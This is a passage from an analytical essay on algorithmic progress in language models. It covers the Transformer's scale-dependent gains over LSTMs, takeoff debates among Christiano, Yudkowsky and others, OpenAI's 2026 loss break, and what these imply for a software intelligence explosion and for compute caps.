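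Christiano had also proposed a test that comes close to the third premise. He wanted to know how much progress comes from innovations that are hard to predict or made by relatively small groups, and how much comes from scaling up and ordinary work in small pieces. By this test, the Transformer's gain at its introduction counts as innovation and the later growth counts as scaling, because by then everyone knew the design and only had to build larger models. Insight therefore gets a smaller share than it would if the Transformer were credited with the full 352.

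Hanson's standard requires a comparison with other fields. Citations are heavily concentrated in a small fraction of papers in every field, and Hanson doesn't regard this as evidence of sudden takeoff. If AI's gains were concentrated in a few insights, that would count against him only if gains in other technologies were less concentrated, which the measurements for language models can't show.

### The graph of LSTMs and Transformers

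The same problem came up in the comments on the 2021 conversations, in an exchange about a graph from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling paper that shows the loss of LSTMs flattening as they grow while the loss of Transformers keeps falling. Christiano had said he wouldn't count the change from LSTMs to Transformers as the kind of jump he was predicting against, because the effect wasn't that large. But he would be surprised by an idea that made the difference between a method that wasn't scaling and one that was.

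The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Transformer had done exactly this. He argued that hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters because LSTMs performed poorly beyond that size. He also cited the slopes that Droppo and Elibol measured for speech. Extending those slopes to GPT-3's budget gave the Transformer only about a sixfold advantage, but Gwern considered this a minimum because the speech models had nearly reached their irreducible loss.

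Christiano answered that the pattern in a graph like this wouldn't produce a sudden takeoff even if it described general AI. If the old method flounders at about the scale where researchers are already working, the new method is only somewhat better when they find it. He said he would concede the point if existing methods floundered at $10^{25}$ FLOP, researchers were working with $10^{30}$, and the new method was more than ten times as efficient. He didn't think the Transformer was a good example of that case.

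Gwern disagreed, arguing that without the Transformer, OpenAI would have spent its millions on a giant recurrent network, seen little improvement and stopped, and the field would have settled into small refinements. The longer researchers went without the better design, the more unused compute would have built up. Yudkowsky said he had held a vaguer version of the same view. Christiano thought this was a bad guess and offered to bet. He said that what would have happened depends on what other researchers would have tried, which nobody can find out just by looking at the graph.

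Christiano is right about the counterfactual, because a field without Transformers would have had good reason to improve its recurrent networks, and Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that LSTMs also follow power laws. It is still unknown whether LSTMs plateau at large scale or just improve more slowly.

However, Gwern has a better case on the arithmetic than Christiano allowed. Suppose a future design has the same slope advantage over today's that the Transformer has over the LSTM, and that the two curves cross at $10^{25}$ FLOP. At $10^{30}$ FLOP the new design would have a gain of nearly 90, above Christiano's threshold of ten. The Transformer itself roughly fits this pattern, since researchers introduced it when budgets were about five or more orders of magnitude above the point where the fitted curves cross.

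This doesn't settle the matter, because the gain would take years to grow. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, going from $10^{25}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP takes more than eight years, and the gain would pass tenfold after about four. For the jump to be large, thousands of well-funded researchers would have to overlook the design for years while its advantage became easier to see. In 2017 the field was much smaller and had only recently begun to spend heavily on training. Christiano expected both changes to make large jumps less likely, and added that when every experiment is already close to the largest anyone can afford, researchers can't also give a new method ten times the compute.

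Part of the disagreement came from comparing different quantities. Yudkowsky said he would be more surprised if a new method matched the old one with a tenth of the compute than if the old method couldn't catch up with ten times the compute. Christiano agreed that the first was much harder. At 2023 budgets, the Transformer's gain is about 365-fold by the first comparison and about 3,600-fold by the second. Yudkowsky thinks in terms of techniques that saturate, so that more compute stops helping until someone finds a new technique. If the old method levels off completely, the second comparison gives an infinite gain, even if the new method is only modestly better at any budget people have used.

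A smooth loss curve could also hide jumps in what models can do. Gwern argued that a smooth curve may be the sum of hundreds of separate skills that a model learns fairly abruptly, and that scores on individual tasks are much more uneven. If so, a gain that grows by 73% a year in compute could still produce a sudden change in one important ability. This would support Yudkowsky's conclusion but not the argument from scale dependence, because steady scaling without any new insight would have the same effect.

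Even a large insight doesn't necessarily put one project ahead. Google's researchers published the Transformer, and within a few years their competitors were using it to build the best-known language models. An insight gives its discoverer a lasting lead only if it is large when discovered and rivals can't copy it quickly. Its share of past gains isn't evidence about either condition.

### Long refinements and quick ceilings

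Gundlach and colleagues read their results as a history of rare changes in architecture, separated by long periods of refinement. On this reading, Yudkowsky is right about the rare changes, and Hanson and Christiano are right about most of the years in between, when a forecaster who extended the existing trend would usually have done well. But the reading rests on one change of architecture in about a decade, which is little evidence of how often such changes happen. A rate of one every five years fits that evidence as well as one every thirty.

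Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he uses the same evidence to consider how quickly researchers would exhaust the improvements to that successor once they had it, rather than to forecast language models. One view, which he loosely associates with Christiano, is that people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other is that there are always many improvements left, which take thousands of person-years to find and together save orders of magnitude of compute.

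Byrnes favours the view that methods soon approach a ceiling. By his estimate, seven or eight years of work on the core learning algorithm have improved the Transformer by less than a factor of ten, despite an enormous research effort. If a new paradigm behaved the same way, a version close to the best possible would soon follow the first working one. Byrnes therefore takes the short list of improvements since the Transformer as modest support for a sudden takeoff after the next paradigm. Christiano has a similar picture of ordinary research but expects a gradual takeoff.

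The conclusion depends on two further assumptions. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI not to rely on training data for its abilities, which would remove one of the slowest and largest sources of progress in language models. He also expects it to need very little compute to go from random starting weights to human-level ability. Without the second assumption, growing gains count against the conclusion. A Transformer with nearly all of today's refinements would still have been unimpressive at 2018 budgets, and developers would have needed years of fundraising and construction to make it powerful. If a new paradigm had a steeper curve but needed about as much compute, it would also improve only as fast as people could scale it.

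Methods also probably don't always approach their ceiling so fast. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, which are both convolutional networks. For two years, developers of language models used a bad rule for splitting compute, and many papers relied on a learning rate for AdamW that roughly halved its efficiency. Byrnes acknowledges that other case studies might give a different picture and that the analogy isn't strong evidence in either direction.

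### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

A more recent test is OpenAI's record of losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A single large insight is one natural explanation for such a break.

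An old idea whose gain grows with scale can't explain a sevenfold speedup in the decline of loss. When compute grows at a steady rate, a scaling law with a fixed exponent cuts reducible loss by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop in loss slowly shrinks. To speed up the decline sevenfold through its exponent alone, a new method would need an exponent at least seven times as large as the old one, but the Transformer's is only about 1.4 times the LSTM's. Something must have changed more abruptly, whether in the methods, the compute or the measurement.

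The earlier decline in loss was also less steady than the fitted line suggests. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. That drop of 0.08 is about as large as the fitted line's whole decline up to early 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So the loss dropped, stayed about level for a long time, and then dropped again. The decline averages roughly 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 to the model that began producing major results in mathematics,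 which had a loss of about 0.76.

Some of the curve's shape could come from how the gains were measured. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of held-out text is small.

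Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation from METR. Models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, and loss doesn't capture this difference, so a model that reasons well over a long answer can be much more capable than another model with the same loss. While loss stood still, capability could have kept rising because models were getting better at using longer answers. When loss started to fall quickly, capability could have stayed on its old trend if models' use of longer answers was improving more slowly. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

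This would explain why the measures disagree, but not why the loss fell. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) offers a simple explanation for the fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it trained a model known as Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next five or six months left room for more large runs, since outsiders usually estimate that each takes three or four months, and the runs may have overlapped. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and used computing capacity it had been unable to use before. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report.

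A rough calculation shows that the explanation is large enough to work. Take a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 and a scaling exponent of 0.1. The increase in effective compute needed to produce the fall depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which outsiders can only guess:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 times |
| 0.5 | 74 times |
| 0.6 | 540 times |

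Two years of missed growth in training budgets, at 4.1-fold a year, gives a factor of about 17. Two years of better methods, at the 2.1- to 2.8-fold a year that historical estimates suggest, gives another factor of 4 to 8. Multiplied together, they give a factor of 75 to 130, which is enough to explain the first two rows without any unusual insight, but not the third. We can't rule out a breakthrough on this basis, but the size of the break is weak evidence for one.

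A jump in results need not come from one insight. If a company develops many small improvements before it can use them in a large training run, their combined gains appear all at once in the first successful run. From outside, this looks much like the effect of a single large insight such as the Transformer. It also matters for Yudkowsky's original worry about one project pulling ahead, because a company could gain a temporary lead this way even if every improvement were small.

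One technique can also produce several breaks in a trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts begun that year, nostalgebraist (2024) looks at the frontier of an index that combines many capability tests. The frontier's growth rate roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models show no change then, but a similar doubling in late 2025. People have attributed the later break to coding agents that speed up AI research. nostalgebraist suggests that it may just be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Someone counting breaks would therefore find two insights where there may have been only one.

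OpenAI could largely settle what caused its own break by training a model with its 2024 methods on a 2026 budget. If that model had nearly the same loss as the new models, the break came mostly from delayed scaling. If it did much worse, ablations of the newer methods could show whether one of them accounts for most of the difference or many each contributed a little.

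## Finding and using such insights when training compute is limited

Nearly all the measured progress in training algorithms happened while compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year. That growth could stop if money, power or chips run short, or if governments cap it. Some forecasters also expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve their own software far faster than anyone can build data centres. They call this a software intelligence explosion if the acceleration sustains itself on fixed hardware.

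In each case, researchers would have to find and use ideas with experiments and training runs no larger than today's. Small experiments might miss an idea that helps only at large scale. And if much of past progress came from old ideas becoming more useful as training compute grew, progress with fixed compute would be slower than the historical rate.

### Searching with small experiments

Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-e Guess*, sorted well-known improvements into two groups. A compute-independent advance gives a similar gain at low and high compute. A compute-dependent one does little or even harm at low compute and helps a lot at high compute. They took one set of gains from published results, mostly the papers that introduced each method, and measured another on scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with 50 to 110 million parameters:

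| Improvement | Group | Gain from published results | Gain in their experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 10 to 50 | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8 | no reliable result |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 1 in training | 0.91 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 2 to 4 | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.7 | 1.42 to 1.54 |
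| Layer normalization | independent | 1.67 | 2.24 to 2.35 |

(Sparse attention connects each word to only some of the earlier ones.)

FlashAttention's apparent loss arises because the operation count multiplied the number of training steps by the average share of the chip's peak speed in use. FlashAttention raised that share from 11.3% to 15.0%, so it seemed to use more operations, but it also cut the training time from 330 minutes to 250. Multiplying the share by the time shows that both runs used almost the same number of operations, so the gain is about 1. The same correction raises the combined gain of the three compute-independent methods from about 3.1 to about 3.5.

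Josephson (2025), one of the team, drew a much bigger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that this makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances.

The experiment is very weak evidence for this. Multi-query attention is the only compute-dependent method with a reliable result, and its purpose is to save memory when a finished model writes text, which training loss doesn't measure. The classification of the other methods is based on reading papers, and some of those papers support the opposite conclusion. The Transformer's gain of 10 to 50 comes from the original translation experiments of 2017, in which the Transformers took between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a tiny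 amount by today's standards. Researchers could therefore see at small scale that the Transformer was better, even though its gain only reached hundreds of times the compute at larger scale.

Some large-scale gains can be calculated without an experiment. A Transformer keeps two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier word, in every layer and every attention head (one of several parallel copies of the mechanism that connects words). A model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, 128 numbers in each list and 2 bytes per number stores 2.6 megabytes per word, or 262 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 words. That is several times the memory of one H100 chip. Multi-query attention shares one pair of lists among all the heads in a layer, which cuts the total to about 4 gigabytes. Anyone could have done this calculation in 2019, but it takes experiments to find out whether the sharing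 harms the model's predictions more as models grow. The benefit also appeared early, in the small translation models of the original multi-query attention paper, for which Foley and colleagues cite a 12-fold speed-up in generating text.

### What past innovations cost to find

More direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Nine used a negligible amount, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a few test steps on many chips are enough to check them. By his figures, half of the 36 used less than $10^{21}$ FLOP and seven used more than $10^{23}$.

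The amount of compute used to develop an idea had little to do with whether its gain grows with scale. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The experiments in the SwiGLU paper took 14 times as much, for a small change whose gain seems to be constant. The experiments behind the correction of Kaplan's rule took about 2,600 times as much as the Transformer's. Later researchers recovered the corrected rule from models with fewer than a billion parameters, but only once they knew which settings to fix.

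A company with a fixed amount of hardware could still run a huge number of experiments at these sizes. One of today's largest pretraining runs uses about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is enough to repeat everything in the Transformer paper 12 million times, or the experiments that corrected Kaplan's rule nearly 5,000 times.

Less encouragingly, Barnett estimates that the compute used to develop each innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, leaving out innovations that took negligible compute. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Perhaps researchers had used up the ideas that small experiments can reveal, or perhaps they used more compute because they had more. We can't tell which from Barnett's data. He counts only published successes, so he misses failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, but he also notes that researchers with less compute would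 have used it more carefully. Experiments were still shrinking relative to the largest training runs, which grew about fourfold a year.

In a related objection, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few experiments come near frontier scale. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent ideas. This is a good argument that large companies have an advantage over university groups. But Josephson also concedes much of Davidson's point, because a company whose compute stopped growing would still have those hundreds of chips.

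### Extrapolating from the slope

Even a company with a large budget can discard good ideas by testing them in the wrong way. Foley and colleagues quote Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing the usual process, in which researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the successful ones at medium scale, and take those that still work into larger experiments. This process throws out any idea that is worse than the current method at small scale and better only at larger scale.

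Testing such an idea at two or more scales can keep it from being wrongly discarded. Suppose its gain is 0.80 at $10^{17}$ FLOP and 0.95 at $10^{18}$. On either test alone, the idea looks like a failure. But if the gain follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, it passes 1 at about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and reaches 2.7 at $10^{24}$.

The prediction is very sensitive to error. If the second measurement should have been 0.90, the gain at $10^{24}$ is only 1.8, and if it should have been 1.00, the gain is 3.8. In general, suppose the experiments cover $t$ orders of magnitude and the prediction extends $e$ further. A small percentage error in the gain at the largest experiment then grows by a factor of about

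$$1 + \frac{e}{t}$$

Here $t = 1$ and $e = 6$, so a 5% error grows to roughly 35 to 40%. Widening the tests to three orders of magnitude below $10^{18}$ would reduce the factor by which the error grows from 7 to 3. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, a 5% error in compute corresponds to only 0.5% of the reducible loss, so both methods need very careful measurement.

Developers do successfully extrapolate from small training runs to larger ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs with at most a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was forecasting the results of one recipe it already knew well. Choosing between two recipes requires an accurate forecast of the difference between them, and usually nobody yet knows how to tune the newer one.

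Poor tuning can distort the measured slope of a gain, meaning how it changes with scale, as easily as its size at a given scale. The disagreement over whether Muon's advantage fades came largely from the rules used to adjust settings to model size, and Kaplan's rule was extrapolated from small runs with unsuitable settings. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Fitting slopes would catch some of these, because the slope is negative when a gain shrinks with scale.

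Fitting a trend to results from small models would not detect a method that only works above some threshold of capability, because there is no trend below the threshold. The essay suggests that training on human ratings and training for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, though people could have had the ideas then. A laboratory looking for such a method has to start with a model that is already capable enough. If its compute were frozen, it would at least still have its existing models.

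Small gains are also hard to tell apart from better tuning. For instance, tuning a single setting of AdamW roughly doubled its speed on a small model, so an untuned comparison could have hidden any new optimizer with a gain below 2x. Forethought points out that growing compute makes a scale-dependent idea easier to notice, because its gain eventually becomes too large for a well-tuned older method to match. Researchers with a fixed budget don't get this help and need better experiments instead.

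### Progress at a fixed budget

The second problem is how much ideas are worth once found. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues to compare two scenarios. In one, training compute follows the frontier from 2017 to 2025, and the total efficiency gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold. In the other, training compute stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and the gain is 155-fold. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first scenario and about every 13 months in the second, so holding compute fixed roughly halves the speed of progress.

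The later revision of the paper barely changes this result. With the same allowance for other innovations, the revised curves give gains of roughly 9,000-fold at the 2025 frontier and 160-fold at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and the doubling times stay at about 7 and 13 months. The dates are a bigger problem, because the gains are measured against LSTMs and so include the advantage the Transformer already had when it appeared. Gundlach elsewhere dates the same 155-fold gain to 2012 to 2023. If the gain took those eleven years, efficiency at fixed compute doubled only every 18 months.

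Either way, the average doesn't show that nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from a single change, the switch to Transformers. The other innovations in the revised reconstruction together give only a 2.6-fold gain, and at that rate efficiency would take almost six years to double.

That is probably too pessimistic, because the reconstruction leaves out better data and many small tricks. Two small-scale measurements that didn't involve the switch to Transformers suggest faster progress. The rate was about 1.57-fold a year in Patel and Han's experiment with recipes and datasets and about 1.6-fold a year in the NanoGPT speedrun, or a doubling roughly every 18 months in both. They measure different things, so some of the agreement may be luck, but they make a fixed-compute rate of 1.6-fold a year plausible for small models.

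### Why the odds of an explosion could go down or up

Whether a software intelligence explosion happens depends on how quickly research on algorithms runs into diminishing returns. Models of the process usually express this with a parameter $r$, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. Once AI systems do the research on fixed hardware, doubling efficiency also doubles the research they can do. Each further doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and keeps slowing if $r$ is below 1. For example, each doubling takes 71% as long as the previous one when $r = 2$, and twice as long when $r = 0.5$.

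Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A common way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If growing training budgets inflated the efficiency growth rate, the estimate is too high. Correcting for this with Forethought's two doubling times would cut the estimate roughly in half.

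But Forethought also gives a reason to raise the odds. If each level of compute makes a new pool of ideas useful, researchers can infer little about the next pool from the ones they have explored so far. An explosion that began after training runs had reached $10^{32}$ FLOP might yield many algorithms that are useless today. Forethought draws an analogy to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet lets humans do calculations that no other primate can.

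This is a better argument for uncertainty than for higher odds, since the next pool could also be poorer. The speed of recent budget growth is a more concrete reason for optimism about progress at a fixed budget, because it has left researchers only a few years to look for ideas that became useful at recent scales. If compute stopped growing now, they could still find those ideas. However, growth would no longer add new ideas to the pool, so returns would probably diminish faster as the search went on.

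### Davidson's argument about recent baselines

Davidson accepts that scale dependence counts against an explosion but expects the effect to be small. The inflation is large when the baseline is an LSTM, because budgets have grown by many orders of magnitude since anyone used one. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with their own methods from a few months or a year earlier. Both models then use old ideas such as the Transformer, so the gains from those ideas cancel out. Only the newest ideas can inflate the estimate, and only by as much as their gain grew from one compute budget to the next.

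In his invented example, a company triples its training compute between 2025 and 2026. Its new methods have a 3.3-fold gain over the old ones at the 2026 budget, but only a 2.5-fold gain at the 2025 budget. The 2.5-fold gain is the relevant one because an explosion would happen at fixed compute. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so using 2.5 instead of 3.3 lowers $r$ by 24%.

Real improvements give an idea of how big the correction might be. The table assumes that compute triples and the measured gain is 3.3-fold, as in the example, and varies how quickly the year's gain grows with compute:

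| Growth of the gain | Overstatement | Corrected gain | Fall in $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the Transformer's over the LSTM | 1.53 | 2.2 | 35% |
| As in Davidson's example | 1.33 | 2.5 | 24% |
| Like a sparse mixture of experts' over a dense model | 1.12 | 3.0 | 9% |
| Like the gain from the boundary operator, extra layers and growth during training | 1.04 | 3.2 | 3% |

The first row applies only if a whole year of progress is as scale-dependent as the Transformer, which is unlikely in most years. The later rows are more typical of recent architectural changes, so the evidence supports Davidson's claim that the correction is modest. Reinforcement learning could be an exception, since nobody has measured how its gain grows with scale.

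A modest correction can still decide the outcome if $r$ is close to 1. Suppose the inputs to research also tripled over the year. The uncorrected gain then gives $r = 1.10$, which is enough for an explosion, but the corrected gain gives $r = 0.83$, which is not. If inputs only doubled, $r$ would fall from 1.74 to 1.32, which is still enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more detailed model, in which AIs must both take over more research tasks and get more done per unit of compute. An explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that the rate of efficiency progress is very close to the threshold. That rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other parameters together, so on his estimates even a 9% correction matters.

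Recalculating at the older budget removes the extra gain that an idea got from this year's larger run. It doesn't correct for the possibility that some of the year's ideas were discoverable only because budgets had grown in earlier years. During an explosion, growth in compute would no longer bring new ideas within reach. Researchers could look for the effect of earlier budget growth by checking how many recent improvements would still have helped at the budgets of three or five years ago.

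Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would settle the size of the correction. His calculation needs the following:

- the training compute of the old and new models
- a scaling curve for the old methods
- the performance of the new methods at the new budget
- the performance of the new methods at the old budget

The last item is the only one outsiders can't estimate. It requires an extra run at last year's scale, which a company can afford if its budget has since tripled. Estimating $r$ also requires figures for the growth of research staff and experiment compute. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman also discuss the case for making such data public in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

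### Ho's case for a stronger bottleneck

Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, is more sceptical of an explosion. Writing for Epoch AI, he says that scale dependence affects the structure of the usual models as well as their inputs. Those models attribute progress to research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. He knows of none that include larger training runs as a separate source of algorithmic progress, so the models count gains from scaling as the result of research.

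He also makes a correction that raises $r$. Many estimates assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, but his best guess is tenfold. Because growth rates are logarithmic, this change alone about doubles $r$. On balance, he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before he looked into it, but he still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

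Ho suggests that researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding methods with much steeper curves that already help at current budgets, or by finding many improvements that work at every scale. He suspects both are hard, since otherwise people would have found such methods already. He is less sure that it is hard to find better data, including better practice problems for reinforcement learning, which might raise capabilities without more compute.

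Ho and Davidson disagree partly about which correction goes with which estimate. The estimate of a tenfold annual gain comes mostly from comparing recent models, nearly all of which are Transformers. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers therefore did little to inflate it, and Davidson's smaller correction fits it better than halving it to account for that switch. However, the tenfold figure is very uncertain, and much of it may come from better data for the tasks that benchmarks test. Ho himself also observes that capabilities improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that the bottleneck is weaker than the LSTM comparison implies.

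His question about why nobody has found these methods yet is still a fair one to ask of any forecast of very fast progress. At small scale, human researchers with fixed compute seem to have achieved gains of about 1.6-fold a year, excluding rare large jumps. Automated researchers might do far better, but no historical measurement shows by how much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that new experiments are now the best way to get evidence. One such experiment would give several teams, human or AI, the same fixed compute but different amounts of research labour, then measure the gains at a larger scale than the teams could use.

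### Caps on training runs and plans to slow research

Policies that limit compute usually have to account for improvements in algorithms. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP. Its drafters note that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap would become less effective over time. They conclude that governments would also have to ban some research on algorithms. If much of that threefold rate came from growing compute budgets, algorithms would improve more slowly under a cap, and a research ban would be less necessary.

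How long the cap would work depends heavily on the rate. Today's largest pretraining runs use about 500 times as much compute as the cap would allow. A capped run would match them after the following number of years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency under the cap | Years |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 13 |
| 1.9-fold (doubling every 13 months) | 10 |
| 3-fold | 6 |
| 10-fold | 3 |

Forethought's argument makes the upper rows more plausible. But the lower rows are still possible, especially if better data or reinforcement learning can raise capabilities at a fixed budget. It would be risky to give up monitoring research because of a few small experiments with LSTMs.

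A cap on single training runs also doesn't stop anyone from running many small experiments. Barnett considers stricter limits on the total operations a developer may use or the number of chips it may own. Limiting operations to the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of his 36 innovations, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. But he counts every innovation equally, and an idea found under a cap may produce much smaller gains at the capped scale than at larger ones. The limits could also become more restrictive if innovations keep requiring more compute. On his trend, by 2028 the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s, and innovations that need non-negligible compute would take about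 $10^{24}$ FLOP.

Because these gains grow with scale, compute restrictions also affect developers unequally. Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has benefited companies with large models more than those with small ones. Foley and colleagues add that rich laboratories can run more small experiments, and so may find more of the improvements that help everyone. Export controls could therefore widen the gap between countries at the frontier even if they barely slow the discovery of new ideas.

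Some plans let compute grow while slowing research on algorithms, which is the opposite of a compute cap. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that Forethought cites, training runs grow from $10^{26}$ FLOP now to $10^{32}$ in 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. Forethought expects the slowdown to be difficult to achieve, because larger runs make good ideas more valuable and more obvious. For example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, Forethought argues that even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice.

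Suppose an undiscovered design only breaks even with today's methods at $10^{26}$ FLOP but has the same advantage in slope over them that the Transformer has over the LSTM. Based on the fitted curves, it would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 200 at $10^{32}$ FLOP. A test at $10^{28}$ FLOP would already show a sixfold saving. To keep such a design out of use, governments would have to monitor experiments far smaller than the training runs they permit, while the reward for breaking the rules grew every year.
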